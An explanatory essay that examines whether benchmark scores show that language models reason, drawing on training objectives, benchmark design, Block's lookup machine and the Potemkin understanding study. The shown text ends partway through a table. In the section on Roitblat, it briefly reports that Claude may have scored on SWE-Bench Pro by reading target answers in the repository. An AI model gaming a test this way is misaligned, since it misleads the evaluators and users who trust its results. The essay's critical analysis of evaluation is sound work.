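# Do Benchmark Scores Show That Language Models Reason?

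## What language models are trained to do and what a benchmark measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have had further training. To compare models, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a model does well on a benchmark of mathematics or logic problems, its developers often report that it reasons, while other researchers object that the score does not show this. Both sides base their arguments on how developers train the models and what the scoring rules count.

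### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains the training task with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and one sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and treats every word as a single token to keep things simple. Given "The quick brown fox", the model puts out 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, one number for each token. The next word in the training text is "jumps", so training should raise the number belonging to "jumps". Then the model gets "The quick brown fox jumps", and the number to raise belongs to "over". The loss adds up how badly the model did over the whole text:

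$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to that token. The logarithm makes the numbers easier to work with. A model that guessed blindly among 32,000 tokens would give the nine-word sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, whereas the logarithms add up, at about 10.37 per word.

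For example, suppose the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5 and "over" a probability of 0.8. Those two words contribute 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss, or about 0.92 together. Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. After many such adjustments, the model might give the same two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, reducing their contribution to about 0.16.

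The model's whole task is to predict the next word. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the word that comes next in the text, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true or its arguments are valid. Some critics conclude that this is the wrong task for producing reasoning. But the most likely word is often also the correct one, as it is after "The capital of Germany is", another of Patel's examples.

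### From base model to reasoning model

A model with only this training is called a base model, and it can be awkward to use. Patel points out that a base model may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which rewards the model for following instructions or for giving preferred or correct answers.

Olmo 3, a family of models led by the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the stages of training well because its developers released the data and intermediate versions for all of them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report initial training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix that includes crawled text and academic papers, followed by training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This smaller batch deliberately includes instructions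 and written-out "thinking traces", so even the base model has been trained on a good deal of worked problem-solving, and the distinction between it and later versions is less sharp than the names suggest.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. As Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas explain in *Position* (2025), this stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and it counts only the tokens of the response. Preference tuning comes next. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An early and influential case was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using comparisons by human labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, explains that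 OpenAI trained it this way because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Post-training uses much less data than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller "Think" version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all generated by two other models, and about 200,000 preference pairs.

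Then comes reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from base model to this stage. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and a program compares the final answer of each attempt with the known answer, or, for coding problems, runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward. (So does putting the working and the answer inside the required markers.) Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

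$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. Say 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all of them get the format right, so that the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so.

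DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the model's working. During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length.

A reasoning model is a model trained in this way that writes out long working, called its chain of thought, before it answers. It still produces text one token at a time, but its training target is different. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the formulas for both targets. Next-token prediction adds up the log-probabilities of words from existing text, while reinforcement learning averages the reward over text that the model itself produced. So "it was only trained to predict the next word" is true of a base model but not quite true of a reasoning model. DeepSeek's reward, however, depends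 on the final answer and the format, not on whether each step is valid.

### What a benchmark counts

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics that OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers compose 8,500 problems and kept 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and the solver must find how many each person eats if 16 people share them equally. The dataset's solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

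The benchmark scores only the final answer, 6. Accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer, so a model that gets 900 of the 1,000 test problems right scores 90%. A response that sets out all three steps gets the same score as a bare "6" or a response with two mistakes that cancel out. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to judge solutions, using the same final-answer rule to label its training examples. They noted that some solutions marked correct would rest on flawed reasoning.

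A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its first reasoning model, o1, solved an average of 74% of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each. The same model scored 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

People come to read the percentage as a statement about ability mostly because of labels. Cobbe and colleagues offered GSM8K as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". OpenAI presented o1's exam results as showing an improvement in reasoning over GPT-4o, its earlier model. In the results table for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues group three benchmarks under the heading "Reasoning", including a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, on which their best model scores 80.1. A reader can easily conclude from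 that heading that the model is good at reasoning. Some label is unavoidable, since nobody can discuss sixteen benchmarks by listing their items. But the score is only a count of answers, and how well it reflects the ability named in the label is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users claim it measures.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

The label "reasoning" can refer to performance or to process. Reasoning as performance means reliably reaching correct conclusions on problems that need several steps. Reasoning as process means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that both support and cause it. A pupil who works out 8 dozen, then 96, then 6, and who can do the same with the next problem, reasons in both senses. A system that reliably got such problems right without supporting steps would show reasoning only as performance. A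 pupil who follows sound steps but often makes arithmetic mistakes shows reasoning only as process.

Published definitions of reasoning describe sometimes a process and sometimes an ability, often without noting the difference. Chan and colleagues define reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from existing information. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines human reasoning in almost the same words, but as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. A test of outcomes might measure that ability, but researchers would have to look inside the system to find the process, or infer it.

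*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines reasoning in two ways within a few lines. It first calls reasoning a "logical and systematic process", and then, for language models, the "capacity to generate and verify intermediate representations" that connect a prompt to an output. "Capacity" fits a definition of reasoning as performance, but saying that a model verifies these representations is a fairly strong claim about what happens between the prompt and the output. A survey of the field, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), says more openly that researchers observe reasoning mainly through a model's behaviour and often evaluate it that way too.

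In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues changed the examples that users put before a question. Instead of questions with bare answers, they showed the model eight questions with the working written out. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples had bare answers, but with worked examples it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9. On GSM8K, the change more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried.

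Using intermediate text was not entirely new. Huang and Chang's survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), mentions earlier work with "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, and Cobbe and colleagues had already found that one of their models' accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer without any steps. Wei and colleagues called the effect "reasoning" in the title of their 2022 paper, but they wrote in the paper that their results did not settle whether the network is actually "reasoning".

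Two years later, in September 2024, OpenAI launched o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write such working without worked examples in the prompt. "Reasoning model" became the name for a type of product. Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that over these years the word "reasoning" came to describe the format of a model's output instead of a logical process. That seems right about how people use the word, but it doesn't show that the process is absent.

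### Three inferences from one score

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 two-digit addition problems in a set correctly. One might infer that it will get other two-digit additions right, that it can add in bases other than ten, or that it adds by carrying digits rather than just recalling stored sums. Each of these inferences needs separate evidence.

The most modest inference from a benchmark score is that the model would do about as well on more items of the same kind. Even this can be wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test by Horace He. He found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems published before 2021, the cutoff date of its training data, and none out of 10 published later. Mitchell attributed the difference to memorisation. Twenty problems are a tiny sample and GPT-4 is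 long out of date, but the case shows why it matters whether test items were in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

Another inference is from performance on the tasks tested to performance on different tasks. OpenAI declined to draw it after having people with PhDs answer a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, on which o1 beat them. The company said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

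The remaining inference is from how well a model performs to how it produces its answers. Wei and colleagues checked by hand 50 cases in which a model called LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K. They found the written steps correct in all but two, where the model had reached the answer by coincidence. So in 48 cases the written steps supported the answer, but one cannot tell from the steps alone whether they also caused it.

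Models now score near the ceiling on many tests. The best Olmo 3 model, for example, gets 96.2% on MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. The dispute persists because both sides can accept these scores and still disagree about how much they show about performance on other tasks and, above all, about the process that produces the answers. More right answers of the same kind do little to settle that disagreement. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also reports that the companies with the strongest models keep the models' inner workings and raw chains of thought private.

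## The view that a score supports no claim of reasoning without a theory of the system

Some critics hold that a benchmark score, however high, is no evidence that a language model reasons unless someone can also explain how the model gets its answers. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but pieced together from several of them it has five steps:

1. A benchmark contains a finite number of items, so its score directly supports claims only about those items and others drawn in the same way.
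2. Different processes can produce the same correct answers, and some of those processes are not reasoning.
3. Those processes would give different answers on other problems.
4. The score does not reveal which process the model used.
5. Only a theory of how the model produces its answers can reveal that.

If all five steps are true, a score without a theory of the system supports neither the claim that the model uses a reasoning process nor the claim that its success will carry over to different tasks. Steps 1 to 4 are fairly convincing. Step 5 is too strong, though a weaker version is defensible.

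### What a score on 1,000 items covers

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 items right, and the testers drew the items at random from a large pool. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.0135$$

or about 1.4 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 100 items the margin would be 4.3 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.4. A thousand items are therefore plenty for a claim about the pool, and the bare fact that a test is finite is not much of an objection.

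The calculation depends on the random draw, so it gives no margin for items from outside the pool. For example, a table with 8,100 entries (90 × 90) can hold the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. It scores 100% on any 1,000 of those sums but has no entry for 123 + 456. Covering the three-digit sums would take another 810,000 entries. A pupil who knows the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. The pupil and the table get the same score on two-digit sums, however long the test is, but a single three-digit sum would distinguish them.

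The condition that new problems be "drawn in the same way" is stricter than it sounds. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor 2025) describes an experiment in which Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on logical deduction problems produced by one sampling algorithm. BERT then got nearly all the new problems from that algorithm right, but its accuracy dropped a lot on problems from a different algorithm, falling close to chance on the harder ones. Both algorithms sampled from the same space of problems, and the differences between the two sets were too subtle for people to notice. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the training sample. It is a tiny model by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. But it shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on new problems by using a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on the test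 without the ability that the testers want to measure.

Whole benchmarks raise the same doubt. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reported scores, counts a benchmark as solved once a model reaches 80%, and finds that nearly all the unsolved ones are recent. Models that do well on the existing benchmarks in a field often do worse when a harder one appears. The survey suggests that either the new questions are more difficult or contamination had inflated the old scores. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since harder questions also lower the scores of people who reason well.

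### Passing a test for other reasons

Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, presents step 2 as a point of logic. It is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent, to argue that a system is intelligent because it passed a test that an intelligent system would pass. Someone who concludes that it rained because the street is wet makes the same mistake, since a street cleaner could have wet it. Roitblat's main alternative explanation for a pass is that the system memorised the answers. Another is that the test doesn't measure intelligence. He also mentions a report that Claude, Anthropic's model, may have earned part of its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, by reading the target answers in the code repository. He adds that a failed test is inconclusive too, because something as simple as a power cut would make an intelligent system fail.

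His wording needs a correction. He gives the usual assumption as "X is intelligent if and only if it passes the test", which does imply that a system that passes is intelligent. The fault would then be in the assumption, because unintelligent systems can also pass. Either way, in practice someone has to show that a system without the ability would fail.

The charge is correct that a score doesn't prove that a model reasons, but a score can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the model would be to get that score without reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to reason or to have memorised old test questions, and that a model that reasons would pass with a probability of 0.9. If the test has been on the internet for years, a model that memorised might also pass with a probability of 0.9, so a pass leaves the odds at 1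 to 1. If the questions are new and a model that memorised would pass with a probability of only 0.05, a pass moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favour of reasoning. Both inferences have the form that Roitblat calls a fallacy, but in the second case the pass is good evidence of reasoning.

Whether a pass supports a claim of reasoning therefore depends on whether some other explanation makes the pass likely, and Fodor argues that for language models one usually does. Developers choose their training data, model designs and settings partly to raise benchmark scores. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Fodor compares it with coaching for IQ tests, which raises scores but makes them worse predictors of performance on other tasks. Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, in his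 view, because developers can still pick the settings that happen to suit the benchmark. That seems right about modest gains on a well-known test, but it is a weaker explanation of a large gain on problems that only the test's writers had seen.

### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known case for step 2 predates language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He imagined all the conversations a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these conversations is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers records every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible.

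When the questioner types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for the full hour, whatever the questioner types. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

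He also gave a more everyday example, in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into his game against the other, so in effect they play each other. Anyone who saw only Jones's moves would think he was a genius.

Nobody could build the conversation machine. Even if the questioner had only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn, 30 turns would make 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's own argument survives this objection because he wanted to show that sensible behaviour doesn't by itself amount to intelligence, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough for that. But the impossibility matters a good deal if the machine is used as a model of how chatbots work. Roitblat comes close to using it this way when he says that recorded remarks and replies are exactly what language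 models have been trained on. Training on recorded text is different from storing it whole, though, and he himself describes the models as "lossy compression" of their input. A system that compresses has to work out much of its output from something shorter than a list, and studies of the models' internals would have to show how it does so.

Lookup is a realistic explanation of a high score on a public benchmark, but not of an hour of free conversation. The answers to 1,000 fixed questions fit in a table small enough to store on a phone.

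Block also claimed less than some of the people who cite him. He did not require an intelligent system to work as people do, and wrote that it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent just because they processed information quite differently from humans. He concluded only that some processes rule out intelligence. His account of what his machine lacks was limited to saying that its processing isn't rich enough, and perhaps that it has no general principles for learning and solving problems. He compared his position to rejecting a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, which one can do without having a better definition. His paper supports step 2 but not step 5, since he recognised a clear case of non-reasoning without any theory of what reasoning is.

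### From answers to processes

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, applies the same thought to benchmarks. For any output $o$, let $M(o)$ be the set of mechanisms that could have produced it. If $o$ is the correct answer to a mathematics problem, $M(o)$ includes breaking the problem into parts and applying a principle to each. It also includes matching the problem to a similar one from training, and exploiting a superficial feature such as the format of a multiple-choice question. There may also be hybrids that nobody has described well. The benchmark records only $o$, not which mechanism produced it.

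This view is step 4, and it is plainly true of a bare accuracy figure. Konigsberg goes further, saying no better benchmark could help because any evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs leaves the same gap. His own examples from psychology are evidence against this claim. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and the children called them "wugs". They had never heard the word, so they could not have remembered its plural and must have applied a rule. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of difference, as though they were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed.

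Both experiments recorded only what the researchers presented and how people responded. Psychologists could still draw conclusions about the process because rival processes would lead to different responses on these tasks. Konigsberg accepts that behaviour is indispensable evidence, and he counts tests with altered questions as evidence about process. His argument is much stronger if it is limited to accuracy scores.

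He also agrees with engineers who say they need to know only that a system works, as long as they use it in the conditions in which they tested it. Once they use it elsewhere, he argues, the process matters, because a system that reasoned to its answers will generalise differently from one that matched patterns. This is step 3, and the addition table is a simple case of it. However, step 3 is not true of every pair of processes. Adding from left to right and adding from right to left are different procedures, but they agree on every sum.

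### What a theory would add

Nobody has checked most of the sums that a pocket calculator can do. An eight-digit calculator accepts 100 million whole numbers, which makes 10¹⁶ pairs to add, and checking a billion pairs a second would take nearly four months. Engineers can trust it anyway because they know how it works. In a simple design, the calculator adds one pair of digits at a time, along with any carry from the previous pair. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are 200 cases. If the adding step is right in all 200, and the calculator passes each carry on correctly, then every sum that fits on the display is right. A small number of checks, combined with a theory of the calculator, gives more certainty about the 10¹⁶ cases than any random sample could.

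The theory also predicts the calculator's mistakes. An eight-digit calculator cannot display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. If it keeps only the digits on its display, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999 instead of 1. A test of a thousand random two-digit sums would reveal neither problem.

How detailed does such a theory have to be? Konigsberg borrows an answer from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information:

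| Level | What it describes | Example: adding 47 and 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | what the system computes | the sum, 85 |
| Algorithmic | the procedure it follows | adding 7 and 8, carrying 1, then adding the tens; or finding 85 in a table |
| Implementational | the physical parts that carry out the procedure | transistors, the beads of an abacus, or a brain |

A benchmark score is evidence about the computational level, and only for the inputs in the test, but reasoning and lookup differ at the algorithmic level. The critics therefore need an account of the procedure that is good enough to predict new results, especially failures. They don't need an account of every number inside a language model, just as nobody needs to know about a calculator's transistors to tell whether it adds by carrying digits or by looking up sums.

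Konigsberg attempts such predictions. He suggests testing a model on problems with a familiar structure and new content, and on problems with a new structure and familiar content. He argues that a system that reasons by combining principles should find the familiar structure easy and the new structure hard, and that a system that memorises should show the opposite pattern. The prediction for the memorising system looks doubtful, because a system that matches surface features would probably respond to a familiar story with the answer to the old problem, which would be wrong for the new structure. Both systems would then do badly on the new structure, and researchers would have to tell them apart by the kind of mistake they made. His general point that different mechanisms fail differently still holds, but deriving the right predictions takes a more exact theory of memorisation than anyone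 in this debate has offered.

The demand for a theory applies to the critics as well. If a score cannot show that a model reasons because nobody knows how the model works, then the same ignorance prevents anyone from concluding that it doesn't. Konigsberg accepts this and calls the matter an open empirical question. Fodor, however, said in February 2025 that reasoning models appear to generate many candidate solutions and use a learned scoring rule to pick the most plausible, and that if so they mimic reasoning instead of doing it. One of the ways OpenAI ran o1 was similar, with 1,000 attempts at each problem. But Fodor's description does not fit what DeepSeek published about R1-Zero, where the program compared groups of attempts to train the model. Fodor hedged his claim and noted that the models were too new for much independent evaluation, but his denial that they reason rests on a theory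 of how they work that was largely guesswork.

### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

Examiners use no theory of how brains work when they conclude that someone who passes an exam understands the subject. Defenders of benchmarks ask why models should face a stricter standard. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people get things wrong in a limited number of ways. This reply doesn't depend on any view about what goes on inside a model.

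Their framework starts with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings of text that are relevant to it. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ all those that a language model might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of test strings that is enough to identify human understanding:

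$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A person who gets every keystone question right must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers.

Suppose, for example, that a haiku is any poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people make only two mistakes about this. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, and others accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total. The table shows which of three poems count as haiku under each rule.

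| Rule | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 7-5-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | haiku | not | not |
| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | not | haiku | not |
| Human mistake: any 17 syllables | haiku | not | haiku |
| Model's mistake: first and last lines have 5 | haiku | haiku | not |

The 5-7-5 and 7-5-5 poems together form a keystone set $S$, because a person who accepts the first and rejects the second must be using the correct rule. A model with the rule in the bottom row gives the same two answers, so it agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$, but its interpretation is not $f^*$ and it is wrong about the 5-8-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

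They prove that keystone questions are a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people and in no others. Elsewhere they say that exams are valid *only* if this condition holds, which doesn't follow. A model with some strange misunderstanding would still fail the exam if the misunderstanding led it to answer a keystone question wrongly. The exam is invalid only if a model can misunderstand the concept and still answer every keystone question correctly. One can test whether models have such misunderstandings.

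There is some reason to expect language models to answer questions differently from people. Fodor points out that machines have long played chess and proved theorems, which take intelligence in people, without having general intelligence. He also looks at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on its hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both groups of questions. The things that make a question hard for people apparently did not make it hard for those models, so the models were probably not answering as people do.

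### The Potemkin experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for one kind of potemkin, the ability to define a concept without the ability to use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone question was to define the concept, and 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions were correct.

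Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three tasks using that concept. It had to say whether an example was an instance, write a new instance under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it would or wouldn't qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked it about the result, it correctly said the words didn't rhyme.

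The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would get half of them right, and the researchers doubled the error rate for that task alone to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means about 27.5% wrong answers, compared with 40% for generating and editing. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, had the lowest failure rate for classifying (0.47) and tied for the highest for editing (0.52).

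Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see the pupil use it. The researchers therefore also required some correct classifications, but the models then did only a little better on ten further questions. If a model has to get all ten right, the test is demanding, since even a model with 90% accuracy would pass only about 35% of the time.

The researchers' other procedure needs no human markers. A model that has correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, writes and answers five related questions, then marks those answers in a separate query. In one case Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then marked that answer as wrong. The researchers also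 had each model write slightly incorrect answers, to catch models that approve of everything. The overall failure rate was 0.62, again on the scale where 1 is chance, so about 31% of the time a model marked as wrong an answer it had meant to be right, or the reverse. Two more reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini, were included in this experiment, and both scored 0.66.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because it doesn't count cases where a model grades its own wrong answer as correct. It is a lower bound on errors of some kind, but not necessarily on misunderstandings of the concept, since a disagreement can also come from a badly worded question or a grading error.

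The biggest weakness is that the study has no human baseline. By the strict definition, anyone whose answers differ from $f^*$ even once lacks the correct interpretation, and people who understand a concept perfectly well still make slips. Some of the tasks are also debatable. For the psychology concepts, the models had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" were examples of a given bias, and experts themselves might not all agree about that. The researchers reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they saw, and they give examples, but they did not measure it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about the missing baseline. Its author still takes the result as some evidence that models generalise badly, guessing that people would fail less than 20 to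 30% of the time. (The post gives overall rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, which halves all three published figures, although the published table rescales only the one for classifying.)

No one appears to have published a rerun on newer models, so the rates describe systems from early 2025 and before. For those systems, the study undermines the inference that a model that correctly defines a concept will also use it correctly. As Mancoridis and colleagues say, it doesn't undermine the more modest inference that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source.

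### Reliable predictions without a mechanism

A good objection to step 5 is that scientists have established that a regularity holds before anyone could explain it. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published his third law, which relates the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun to its distance from it. He found the law by studying the figures for six planets, and two years later he noted that it also held for a different system, Jupiter and its moons. Isaac Newton did not explain why it holds until 1687. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation.

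People can extrapolate well without knowing the mechanism, sometimes to quite different cases. Kepler's law, however, was an exact rule that held for orbits from under three months to more than 29 years, and its predictions for new bodies could easily have turned out wrong. An average score on one benchmark gives no such rule. Results across many unlike tasks would come closer, and they could support a prediction about the next task even if nobody understood the model. They would give less support to a claim about the process behind the model's answers. Similarly, astronomers could use Kepler's law to predict where the moons would be, but they didn't know the cause until Newton explained it.

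Even a claim about process needs much less than a full theory. Suppose a program that takes up one gigabyte correctly adds a hundred pairs of seven-digit numbers chosen at random. There are 81 trillion such pairs, far too many for a table of that size, so the program must be calculating. We can know this without looking inside the program, because we know the limit on its memory and have given it a test that a lookup table would fail. Step 5 should therefore require only enough knowledge of the system to say which other processes could have produced the score, and a test on which those processes would do badly. This requirement is easy to meet for addition but much harder for a language model trained on trillions of words, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts it might have learned.

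## The view that predicting the next word is a different task from reasoning

Some critics doubt that language models reason because developers first train them to predict the next token. They argue that this task is different from reasoning, so a model's correct answers are by-products of something else. They can make this argument without a full list of the shortcuts a model might have learned, which nobody has. The argument works fairly well against tests of base models. It is weaker against models with post-training, and it cannot show on its own how any model gets its answers.

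### Likely text and correct text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considered the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The user wants to know about the Moon landing, but Shanahan argued that the user is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given all the text that people have published. "Neil Armstrong" happens to be a good answer to both questions. The model performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where the only fact to get right is the wording of the rhyme.

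Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, repeat the Moon example and add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They think models produce text that looks like reasoning because people put reasoning into the training text. They argue partly that the models work by statistics. But they also describe Bayesian networks, which are also statistical, as finding the best explanation of a patient's symptoms by calculating which is most probable. A statistical process can therefore draw inferences. A better version of their objection is that a language model's probabilities are about words, not diseases.

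Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, base an argument about testing on the contrast between likely and correct text. They leave aside whether models can "really" reason. Suppose researchers train a program to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, and someone then tests how well it identifies the patient's gender from the same images. If it did worse with older patients, that would not show that programs of this type are bad at identifying older people's gender, because nobody trained this one to do it. Chan and colleagues think the same is true of a base model given a logic problem, because its training favours likely continuations and any valid conclusions it produces are incidental.

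The comparison exaggerates how different the two tasks are. A patient's gender usually has little to do with whether a tumour is malignant, whereas the correct answer to a problem is very often the text that comes next. A model that can find correct answers will therefore predict text better.

Chan and colleagues argue that training only on good text would not remove the mismatch, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. In a training corpus for the OLMo models, they found one passage demonstrating a common mistake about supply and demand and another showing how a student might get a Bayesian inference problem wrong. A base model might therefore answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Scoring programs often record only the "C", so the tester cannot tell whether the model failed to solve the problem or was continuing a text that gives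 a wrong answer on purpose.

### Valid and invalid conclusions from one pattern

Chan and colleagues illustrate their argument with two circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to carry out a particular computation. One completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names in the text, suppresses the one that has appeared twice, and outputs the other, "Mary". The other circuit, called an induction head, repeats sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, the induction head raises the probability of "Potter".

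If a model had only these two circuits and was given some premises followed by "Therefore,", it would output the name that had appeared only once, then repeat the words that followed that name earlier.

| Premises | Model's conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
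| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

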